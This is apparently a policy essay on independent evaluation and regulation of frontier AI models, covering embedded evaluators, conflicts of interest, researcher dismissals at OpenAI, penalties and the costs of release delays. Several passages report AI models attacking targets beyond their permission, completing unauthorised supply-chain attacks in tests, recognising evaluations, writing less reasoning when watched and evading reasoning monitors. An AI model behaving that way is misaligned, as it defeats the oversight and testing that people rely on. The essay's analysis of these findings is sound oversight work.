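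Back-checks might work better for AI than for factories in one respect, because a saved copy of a model stays the same while a factory's emissions change from day to day. A second evaluator could rerun the first one's tests on that copy, but would need a record of exactly what the first one did. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, written after a fault at the commercial evaluator Irregular, argues that every evaluation should leave such a record. A test environment that should have been sealed off could reach the internet, and an OpenAI model attacked a real website it mistook for part of the exercise. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to one faulty scenario, which it fixed. A second team might have noticed the fault sooner, so back-checks could help even when evaluators are honest.

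The checks would have to be more frequent than in Gujarat. With a 20% chance of a back-check each time, an auditor who falsified ten visits would have an 89% chance of being checked at least once. An AI evaluator that completed three assessments a year would have a 49% chance of being checked at least once that year. With so few assessments, a regulator could check part of every one.

Paying for accuracy is the least promising feature. The colleges could measure the same smoke with the same equipment, but two careful evaluators can disagree about whether a model might escape its developer's control, and there is no known answer to check them against. A bonus for matching the second evaluator would reward conventional opinions. Such a bonus might suit simple questions, such as whether a given prompt gets past a filter.

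### Boeing's employees as inspectors

Gujarat's experiment made auditors less dependent on the firms they inspected, whereas American aviation had been giving manufacturers more control over the people who checked their designs. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf, and from 2009 Boeing selected and managed its own approvers through a unit that the agency oversaw.

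Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Some Boeing employees acted for the FAA and were supposed to put its interests first, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. After investigating the crashes, a House committee reported in 2020 that some of these employees had known of problems and had not told the agency. It also published a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the employees who responded perceived undue pressure.

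The FAA had a practical reason to delegate. Its acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Airline safety had also improved greatly over the decades in which manufacturers' employees did some of the work. In December 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve these employees individually and forbade managers to interfere with their work.

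METR's staff at Anthropic are in a better position than Boeing's representatives because they work for METR. A developer's own risk officer is a closer parallel to those representatives. If a law gave CAISI a veto but too few staff to use it, CAISI might come to accept the developers' own sign-off, much as the FAA did. Independence alone would not have solved everything at Boeing, because inspectors can miss a late change that nobody tells them about, whoever pays them. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in the design, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change.

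### Examiners inside banks

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic defends comparing embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners by arguing that a large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider does. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

American law gives bank examiners a right of entry that the bank cannot withdraw. Their agency pays them and can fine the bank or order it to change its conduct. A senior examiner who leaves the agency generally has to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently examined. No law provides any of this for METR's team. Anthropic invited the team in and could ask it to leave, though dismissing it after a critical report would look bad.

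Team sizes differ too. In comments collected by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs contrasts METR's six people with the large, rotating teams at big banks. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and says they should be treated as a pilot. That is fair, although a small team can do useful work if it picks a few questions and says which ones it did not examine.

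More examiners would not be enough. JPMorgan Chase had about 65 resident examiners from its main federal regulator in 2012, but they did not recognise the danger of the positions on which its London traders lost more than $6 billion that year. Examiners did find problems at Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. An embedded AI evaluator could also miss a danger or respond too weakly to one it found, and it lacks the power that the Federal Reserve was slow to use.

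### Who pays the evaluators, and who knows whom

METR is well funded for its field. In August, it reported in its list of updates that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, around seven times CAISI's annual budget. It takes no payment from AI companies or their employees for its assessments, so a developer cannot directly threaten METR's income, but can still threaten the access its work depends on.

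METR also has personal ties to the companies. It disclosed in one report that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

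Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will usually have met one another. A conflict-of-interest rule as strict as the one for accountants might exclude everyone qualified to do the work. A narrower rule could bar people from assessing a company where they have a partner, a close friend or shares, but let them assess its rivals. A waiting period before taking a job could also apply only to jobs at the company the person had assessed.

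Commercial evaluators have more obvious conflicts of interest. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for this work directly but has discussed pilots that nonprofits would fund themselves. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership to promote the use of Anthropic's products.

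One of Anthropic's conditions for evaluators is that they not depend financially on the company they assess. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would let a developer pay an evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the findings, so Accenture's fee might be acceptable. The joint business group probably would not be, because the letter also rules out other significant business between the developer and the evaluator. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its staff who sell Anthropic's products would not welcome a damning report from their colleagues.

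OpenAI's four evaluators include Goodfire, which makes tools for examining what happens inside models. TheZvi notes that Goodfire will use its own platform for the assessment. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in 2025 and so owns part of an evaluator working inside OpenAI. The stake may be too small to matter, but a disclosure rule should cover investments by rivals as well as by the company under review.

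Insurers could choose and pay the evaluators instead. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the risk. The German boiler owners whom Koivula and Tlaie describe similarly combined inspection with insurance. An insurer that has to pay for explosions has a reason to want honest inspections. But it loses at most the policy limit, and a catastrophe could cost far more. It could also respond to a dangerous model by charging a higher premium, which would not delay the release.

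In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in Just Security in October, the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad (2026) poses what she calls inconvenient questions about whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Aswad has served on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Meta funds the board through a trust, which it set up with an irrevocable $130 million in 2019, so the company cannot take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. AI developers could endow evaluators in the same way. The trust would still need more money eventually, and funding alone would not guarantee an evaluator continued access to the developer.

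Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and set their extent. Legal protection against removal would also do more for METR's independence than another $71 million. A law could allow a developer to remove an evaluator only for a stated cause, such as a leak, and only with a regulator's consent, and could keep the evaluator in place while the regulator decided.

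### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really dismissed because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he spoke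 too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an internal investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had discussed in their public letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It did not publish details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

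Outsiders cannot tell from what the two sides have published whether the dismissals were justified. An employee assigned to help an outside investigation has to share some sensitive information, so whether Korbak broke the rules depends on what the rules were and what he shared. OpenAI may have a good reason that it cannot discuss in public, but it could still show its evidence in confidence to someone both sides trust, who could then say whether the evidence supports the dismissals.

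Whoever is right, OpenAI employees who don't know what they are allowed to tell METR have a reason to say less. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, keep its promise to embed evaluators, and preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, TheZvi considers clear rules for contact with outsiders a key early test of whether the company means it. The November terms, which require Apollo to involve OpenAI before talking to unapproved staff, are clear, but they are unlikely to encourage a nervous employee to talk.

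The case also shows how people move between evaluators and AI companies in this small field. In July 2025, when Korbak and Balesni led an influential paper on monitoring models' reasoning, Korbak worked at UK AISI and Balesni at Apollo Research. Such moves bring evaluators' knowledge into the companies, but they also mean that an evaluator may be questioning former colleagues or a future employer.

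California's SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The protection covers only reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, so it excludes reports to private evaluators. Korbak's warnings to his managers might therefore qualify if they described a grave enough danger, but his conversations with METR probably would not. Legislators could extend the protection to reports made to evaluators whom a regulator has approved, since these evaluators already have a duty to protect the company's secrets.

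### What a fine would have to cost

Even a well-protected evaluator can achieve little if the developer profits from ignoring its results. As with rivals' promises to wait for one another, a fine deters a company that cares only about money if *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the chance that the company is caught and has to pay, *F* is the fine, and *G* is the gain from releasing early.

Suppose a regulator orders an eight-week delay and the model would bring in $300 million a week. Ignoring the order would bring the company $2.4 billion. If the chance of detection and punishment is 80%, the fine must exceed $2.4 billion ÷ 0.8, or $3 billion, to deter it. At 50% the fine must exceed $4.8 billion, and at 20% it must exceed $12 billion.

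The maximum penalties in current laws and bills are far lower. The table shows what they would be in this example, with the EU's fine calculated as if the company had no other revenue.

| Law or bill | Largest fine in the example | Share of the $3 billion needed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million for one violation | 0.03% |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | $3 million for a repeated violation | 0.1% |
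| EU AI Act | $468 million, or 3% of yearly turnover | 16% |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | $560 million for one violation lasting 56 days | 19% |

The company in the example would earn back SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation in about 34 minutes. California would have to prove 3,000 separate violations for the fines to reach $3 billion. The comparison is a little unfair to SB 53, which does not let anyone order a delay. But if a state added that power and kept the same fine, a developer could in effect ignore the order and launch by paying $1 million.

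The $300 million is an assumption, and weekly revenue is a crude measure of the gain. Running the model costs money, and some customers would have waited and bought it eight weeks later. But a company that launches first may keep customers for years. Legislators cannot know these figures in advance, so a fixed maximum will often be wrong.

A law could instead make the company hand over whatever it gained and pay a fine on top. The company then keeps the $2.4 billion only if it escapes punishment, which has a 20% chance. The fine has to exceed 0.2 × $2.4 billion ÷ 0.8, or $600 million, a quarter of the gain. The total is still $3 billion, but the law could set the penalty at 125% of the gain and let a court work out the amount, so the penalty would rise automatically as models became more valuable.

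Raising the chance of detection reduces the fine that a law needs to deter violations. Nobody can hide a public launch, so the main doubt is whether officials will sue and win. Forbidden internal use is much easier to hide, and *p* may be closer to 20%, so embedded evaluators and protected employees matter most there. An AI regulator could also reward people who report violations, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial wrongdoing. It pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million.

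### Court orders, contracts and prison

Anthropic shut down Fable 5 within hours of the Commerce Department's order in June, though it disagreed with the order. The maximum criminal fine for willfully violating the export-control statute is only $1 million, the same as under SB 53, but Anthropic could not have treated it as an ordinary business expense because the violation carries other penalties. The people responsible can face up to 20 years in prison, the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, and the department can take away a company's right to export. Anthropic may also have had other reasons to comply, such as its wider relations with the government.

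An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, also avoids the need to estimate the company's gain. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can keep raising the daily fine until it complies. In the example, with an 80% chance of payment, the daily fine would have to exceed about $54 million. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the FRONTIER Act, describes a version in which a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous. An injunction can come too late, however, because a judge can't stop a release if the developer publishes the weights before the hearing.

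Governments can also stop buying from a company that disobeys. This works quickly and needs no trial, but its effect depends on how much the company sells to the government. The Pentagon's ban in February did not prevent Anthropic from releasing stronger models or selling its shares to the public later in the year. A ban would also deprive the government of a supplier it might need, and an official could use one to punish a company for its politics. A ban limited to the model released in defiance of an order would be harder to abuse.

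Losing permission to sell can hurt a company far more than a fine. In 2021 Boeing agreed to a criminal penalty of $243.6 million over the 737 MAX, as part of a $2.5 billion settlement. The grounding of the aircraft, which lasted 20 months in the United States, cost Boeing around $20 billion. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to review a developer's next model until the developer had withdrawn the one it released illegally. That threat would worry a company that expects its next model to be worth more than its current one.

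When a company is fined, its shareholders pay. Personal liability puts some of the penalty on the executives who decide whether to launch. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives and chief financial officers of American public companies must certify their financial reports, and those who willfully certify a false one face up to 20 years in prison. An AI law could require the chief executive to certify that the evaluator received everything it asked for and that no order to delay was in force.

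Liability can fall on the wrong person. The only individual prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX was Mark Forkner, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The threat of prison could also drive careful people away from safety jobs, or lead them to write less down. The chief executive should therefore sign the certificate, and it should cover only facts that he or she can check. A chief executive can't check whether the model is safe, and should not go to prison for getting that wrong in good faith.

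## When is a delay worth what it costs?

A penalty that makes developers obey sound orders will also make them obey mistaken ones. An official with the power to delay can err by letting a dangerous model out or by holding back a safe one, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Evaluators who flag a model at the slightest sign of trouble will miss few dangerous models but stop many harmless ones. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described a similar dilemma for regulation generally, in which premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but waiting for mature science could take decades and mean tolerating high risks. He suggested that companies adopt rough safeguards early and keep revising them. A regulator has less room to experiment, because a mistaken order can cost a developer billions before anyone revises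 the rule.

### Two tests of the same model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after two tests gave conflicting results. In its own test, designed after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did.

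UK AISI ran both models through simulated hacking scenarios. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. An evaluator might have cleared Astra based on OpenAI's result alone, but would probably have flagged it based on UK AISI's.

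Both results may be accurate, since the tests differed, but either may be a poor guide to how Astra behaves in real use. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half the runs of OpenAI's test, so it may have held back because it expected a grader to check. UK AISI cautioned that awareness of the simulation could have influenced its own results too. That might have had the opposite effect, because a model that thinks its targets are imaginary may attack them more freely. UK AISI still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions.

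OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning "metagaming". It is harmless in itself, but a model must be capable of it to evade monitoring deliberately. Models could already recognise many tests in 2025, when researchers from Apollo Research and the MATS training programme gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best model scored 0.83 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. All nine models answered "test" too often.

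The problem seems to be getting worse. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. She adds that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in TheZvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching.

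Tests of ability have a different weakness, because scores depend on the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on a set of puzzles with one software setup and 62.7% with the standard one. An evaluator who tests hacking ability with standard tools could similarly underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with the same model.

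To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model and has the new one answer instead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also reports that in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. Such tests can measure common faults, but ordinary work will seldom include a request that leads to a catastrophe. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

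Evaluations are still worth having. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that they are among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research doubts that results carry over well to other settings, but still sees fairly strong evidence that current models cheat to finish the immediate task rather than to pursue a long-term goal.

### What an imperfect test is worth

A test can make frequent mistakes and still be good enough to justify a delay. Suppose 2% of models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of safe models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 14% chance (16 in 114) of being dangerous. The test would clear the other 886 models, including four dangerous ones, so a cleared model has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous.

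Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm a dangerous model would do if released on schedule, *a* the share of that harm a delay would avert, and *C* the cost of the delay. On average, a delay is worthwhile when *p* × *a* × *H* > *C*. Suppose an eight-week delay costs $2.4 billion, as in the earlier example about fines, and would avert half of a $50 billion harm. If a flagged model has a 14% chance of being dangerous, delaying it averts an average of 0.14 × 0.5 × $50 billion, or $3.5 billion, which is more than the delay costs. If models are delayed without testing, the chance is only 2%, so each delay averts an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, which is less than it costs.

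All of these numbers are invented, and changing one can reverse the answer. The table shows the average harm averted per model, which has to exceed $2.4 billion for a delay to be worth its cost.

| Assumption changed | Flagged model | Untested model | Cleared model | Which should wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | Flagged models |
| Harm is $2 trillion | $140 billion | $20 billion | $4.5 billion | All models |
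| Delay averts 10% of the harm | $0.7 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.02 billion | None |
| Test catches 40% of dangerous models | $1.9 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion | None |
| Test flags 30% of safe models | $1.3 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | None |

The size of the harm matters most because people's estimates of it differ widely. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion in damage, while some researchers fear human extinction. In this example, no delay would be worthwhile if the harm were $1 billion, but delaying even cleared models would be worthwhile if it exceeded about $1.1 trillion. People who agree on every test result could therefore reach different conclusions about a delay because they assume different harms.

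The share of harm that a delay averts depends on what people do with the eight weeks. If the developer repairs a faulty filter, the delay might avert nearly all the harm. If nobody knows how to fix the fault, the same harm may happen eight weeks later. For a flagged model in this example, the delay has to avert at least 34% of the harm to be worth its cost.

The fourth row of the table shows what could happen if models learned to recognise the test. A flag would be weaker evidence of danger, so delaying flagged models would no longer be worthwhile, even though just as many models would be dangerous. Cleared models would be about three times as likely to be dangerous as before. A regulator that relied on the same test for years might not notice that it had become less reliable.

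A second test could reduce both kinds of cost. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, a model that fails both has a 57% chance of being dangerous, while one that fails only the first has a 3.5% chance. Only about 23 of the 1,000 models would then have to wait the full eight weeks, instead of 114. On these numbers, retesting a flagged model would be worth up to $1.2 billion, the revenue a developer loses in four weeks of delay. But a model that can detect one test can probably detect a similar one, so the second team should use a different method.

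### What users lose

The developer's $2.4 billion in lost revenue doesn't measure society's loss. Some customers would lose little because they could buy a rival's model, but others would have gained far more from the delayed model than they would have paid for it. Amodei writes that he entered the field because he thought AI would be the most effective way to speed up medical research. If a delay made a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year arrive eight weeks later, about 1,500 more people would die. Nobody would know their names, so officials might give those deaths too little weight.

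The loss would be that large only if the drug could not advance without the new model. Researchers could keep using the previous model, and drug trials take years whichever model designed the drug. Rodriguez similarly argues that people could go on finding uses for today's models even if development stopped altogether. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing AI could support years of innovation and growth during a joint pause by the United States and China.

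This reply is weaker for a model that finds software flaws, because defenders need the model before attackers get a similar one. A regulator could let defenders use it during the delay, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Voters seem willing to accept some slowdown. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. It is harder to know how long a delay voters would accept.

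### The American lead over China

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, thinks compulsory reviews would make the United States lose its lead. In August he compared them to a queue at the department of motor vehicles and said "China's gonna win if we do this", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Eight weeks is 15% to 31% of that lead. If three successive delays each set progress back eight weeks, the lead would shrink by five and a half months.

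A delayed release need not set progress back that much, because the company can keep training and using its models internally. It may lose foreign customers to Chinese competitors, but that is a commercial loss rather than a research setback. A pause in training or internal use would reduce the research lead more directly, so the objection is stronger against a broad pause than against an eight-week delay for one flagged model.

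The United States can also try to slow China down. Amodei and TheZvi both think the country has other ways to restrain Chinese developers and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, though TheZvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does. Both support bills to tighten controls on advanced chips. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If so, training a stronger model without better security could help China catch up, and a delay spent protecting the weights might preserve more of the lead than it used up.

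An agreement with China would largely remove the objection, but each side would need to check that the other was complying. Fist, Khan and colleagues report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technology for verifying how countries use their AI chips. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Until there is an agreement, an American regulator has to keep its delays shorter than the US lead over China, and nobody knows exactly how long that lead is.

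### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Sacks also calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. He has a point if the rules cover everyone, because a $1 million audit would take 0.2% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million a year, but 20% for one earning $5 million.

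The usual answer is to exempt small developers. Anthropic's June framework would do this through revenue and spending thresholds, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes. Most startups would be exempt, provided the law did not treat a company that customises someone else's model as that model's developer. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify.

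Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) compares the proposals to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. The board decided whether the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could argue that it did not. A safety regulator has no reason to ask that question, and an AI law could forbid it from asking. But companies might still persuade officials to set standards that their rivals couldn't meet.

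Rules on open models, whose weights anyone can download, are a harder case. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* observes that companies selling access to closed models stand to benefit when governments examine open ones more strictly. A longer review before developers publish weights makes sense for safety, but it would also slow the companies that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI by giving their models away. Governments could limit this advantage by requiring the longer review only for open models capable enough to be dangerous.

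Sacks would prefer the leading companies to slow down voluntarily and face lawsuits if their products cause harm. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the EU will apply strict product liability to software from 9 December, so someone harmed by a defect will not have to prove negligence. One advantage of liability is that its cost rises with the harm a product does, whereas an audit costs a small company almost as much as a large one. But a company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion in damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, which seems the better position for catastrophic risks.

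Some supporters of regulation also suspect Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's September proposals all benefit the company, partly because they would make rivals adopt tests it already runs. Karpf wants stronger government enforcement so that the industry does not design its own rules. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to examine the details of its proposals, but a rule that helps Anthropic can still make the public safer.

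### Models that never leave the company

A company told to delay a release might use the model more itself, because the chips it had set aside for customers would be free for research. The delay could then increase the danger inside the company while keeping customers safe. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

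Risks from internal use also weaken the financial case for delaying a release. Suppose 60% of the expected harm in the worked example comes from internal use. A release delay that averts half of the remaining 40% averts only 20% of the total. For a flagged model, that is $1.4 billion, less than the delay's $2.4 billion cost. Restricting internal use as well could avert more harm, but it would also cost more.

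A regulator first has to know that such a model exists. Fist and colleagues describe two bills that would help. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models that show, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research. These reports would make it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny by never launching a model, but officials would still need the power to restrict internal use if a report alarmed them.

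### A veto in hostile hands

Officials could use a safety power to punish a company for its politics or for what its model says. An official who dislikes a model's answers about an election could delay its release by citing a failed hacking test. A test as inaccurate as the one in the example flags 98 safe models for every 16 dangerous ones. The official could delay the flagged models from unfriendly companies, citing a real test result each time, and let the other flagged models through. This would be easier to detect if the regulator had to treat every flagged model alike and report its decisions to Congress.

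The First Amendment offers some protection. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not use their power over companies to coerce them into suppressing views the government dislikes. But the ruling came about six years after the events in the case, and a model delayed that long would be worthless.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei's November essay has pages on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials who could switch it off. A government may also find a few large companies convenient to control. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that Biden officials told him in private meetings that AI would be a business of "two or three big companies working closely with the government". If his account is accurate, officials as well as companies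 might welcome rules that kept startups out.

The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June without such a law, so refusing to pass one would not remove the danger of officials misusing this power. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Limits like those in the FRONTIER Act would leave officials less room for abuse, provided they could not go back to using export controls.

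### Is a ban needed instead?

Some critics think a power to delay is far too weak. Andrea Miotti, who runs the nonprofit ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". He wants an international ban on superintelligence but would leave other AI development alone. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that tests before release fall far short because there is no technical solution in sight for controlling systems vastly more capable than people. Senator Sanders, who has a bill for a ban, compares slowing down to easing off the accelerator when driving towards a cliff, as Common Dreams reports.

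In the terms of the worked example, these critics think *a* is close to zero. If nobody learns to control superintelligence during the eight weeks, a delay postpones the disaster without averting any of it, however large *H* is. If they are right, this is a good objection to relying on short delays for superintelligence, but it is no reason to release a model with a broken hacking filter that the developer could fix in a week. A government could delay individual models and also ban systems that nobody can control.

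A ban would do much more harm if the fears proved wrong, because people would lose the benefits of the forbidden systems for as long as it lasted. It would also have to work abroad. Miotti wants the United States and its allies to seek agreements with other countries and to deter any country from building superintelligence. But without reliable verification, a government that complied could not be sure its rivals were doing the same.

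TheZvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. The answer would show how much of his opposition depends on China. If he would support a universal pause, the main things he needs are better verification and China's agreement. If he would still refuse, he must think the benefits of continuing outweigh the danger.

Fist and colleagues propose something between a short delay and a ban. The government would decide in advance how much automation of AI research is too dangerous. A company that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This shift could last longer than eight weeks without taking current products away from customers. But the government would need a reliable way to tell when a company had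 crossed the threshold, and companies hold much of the information needed to do that.
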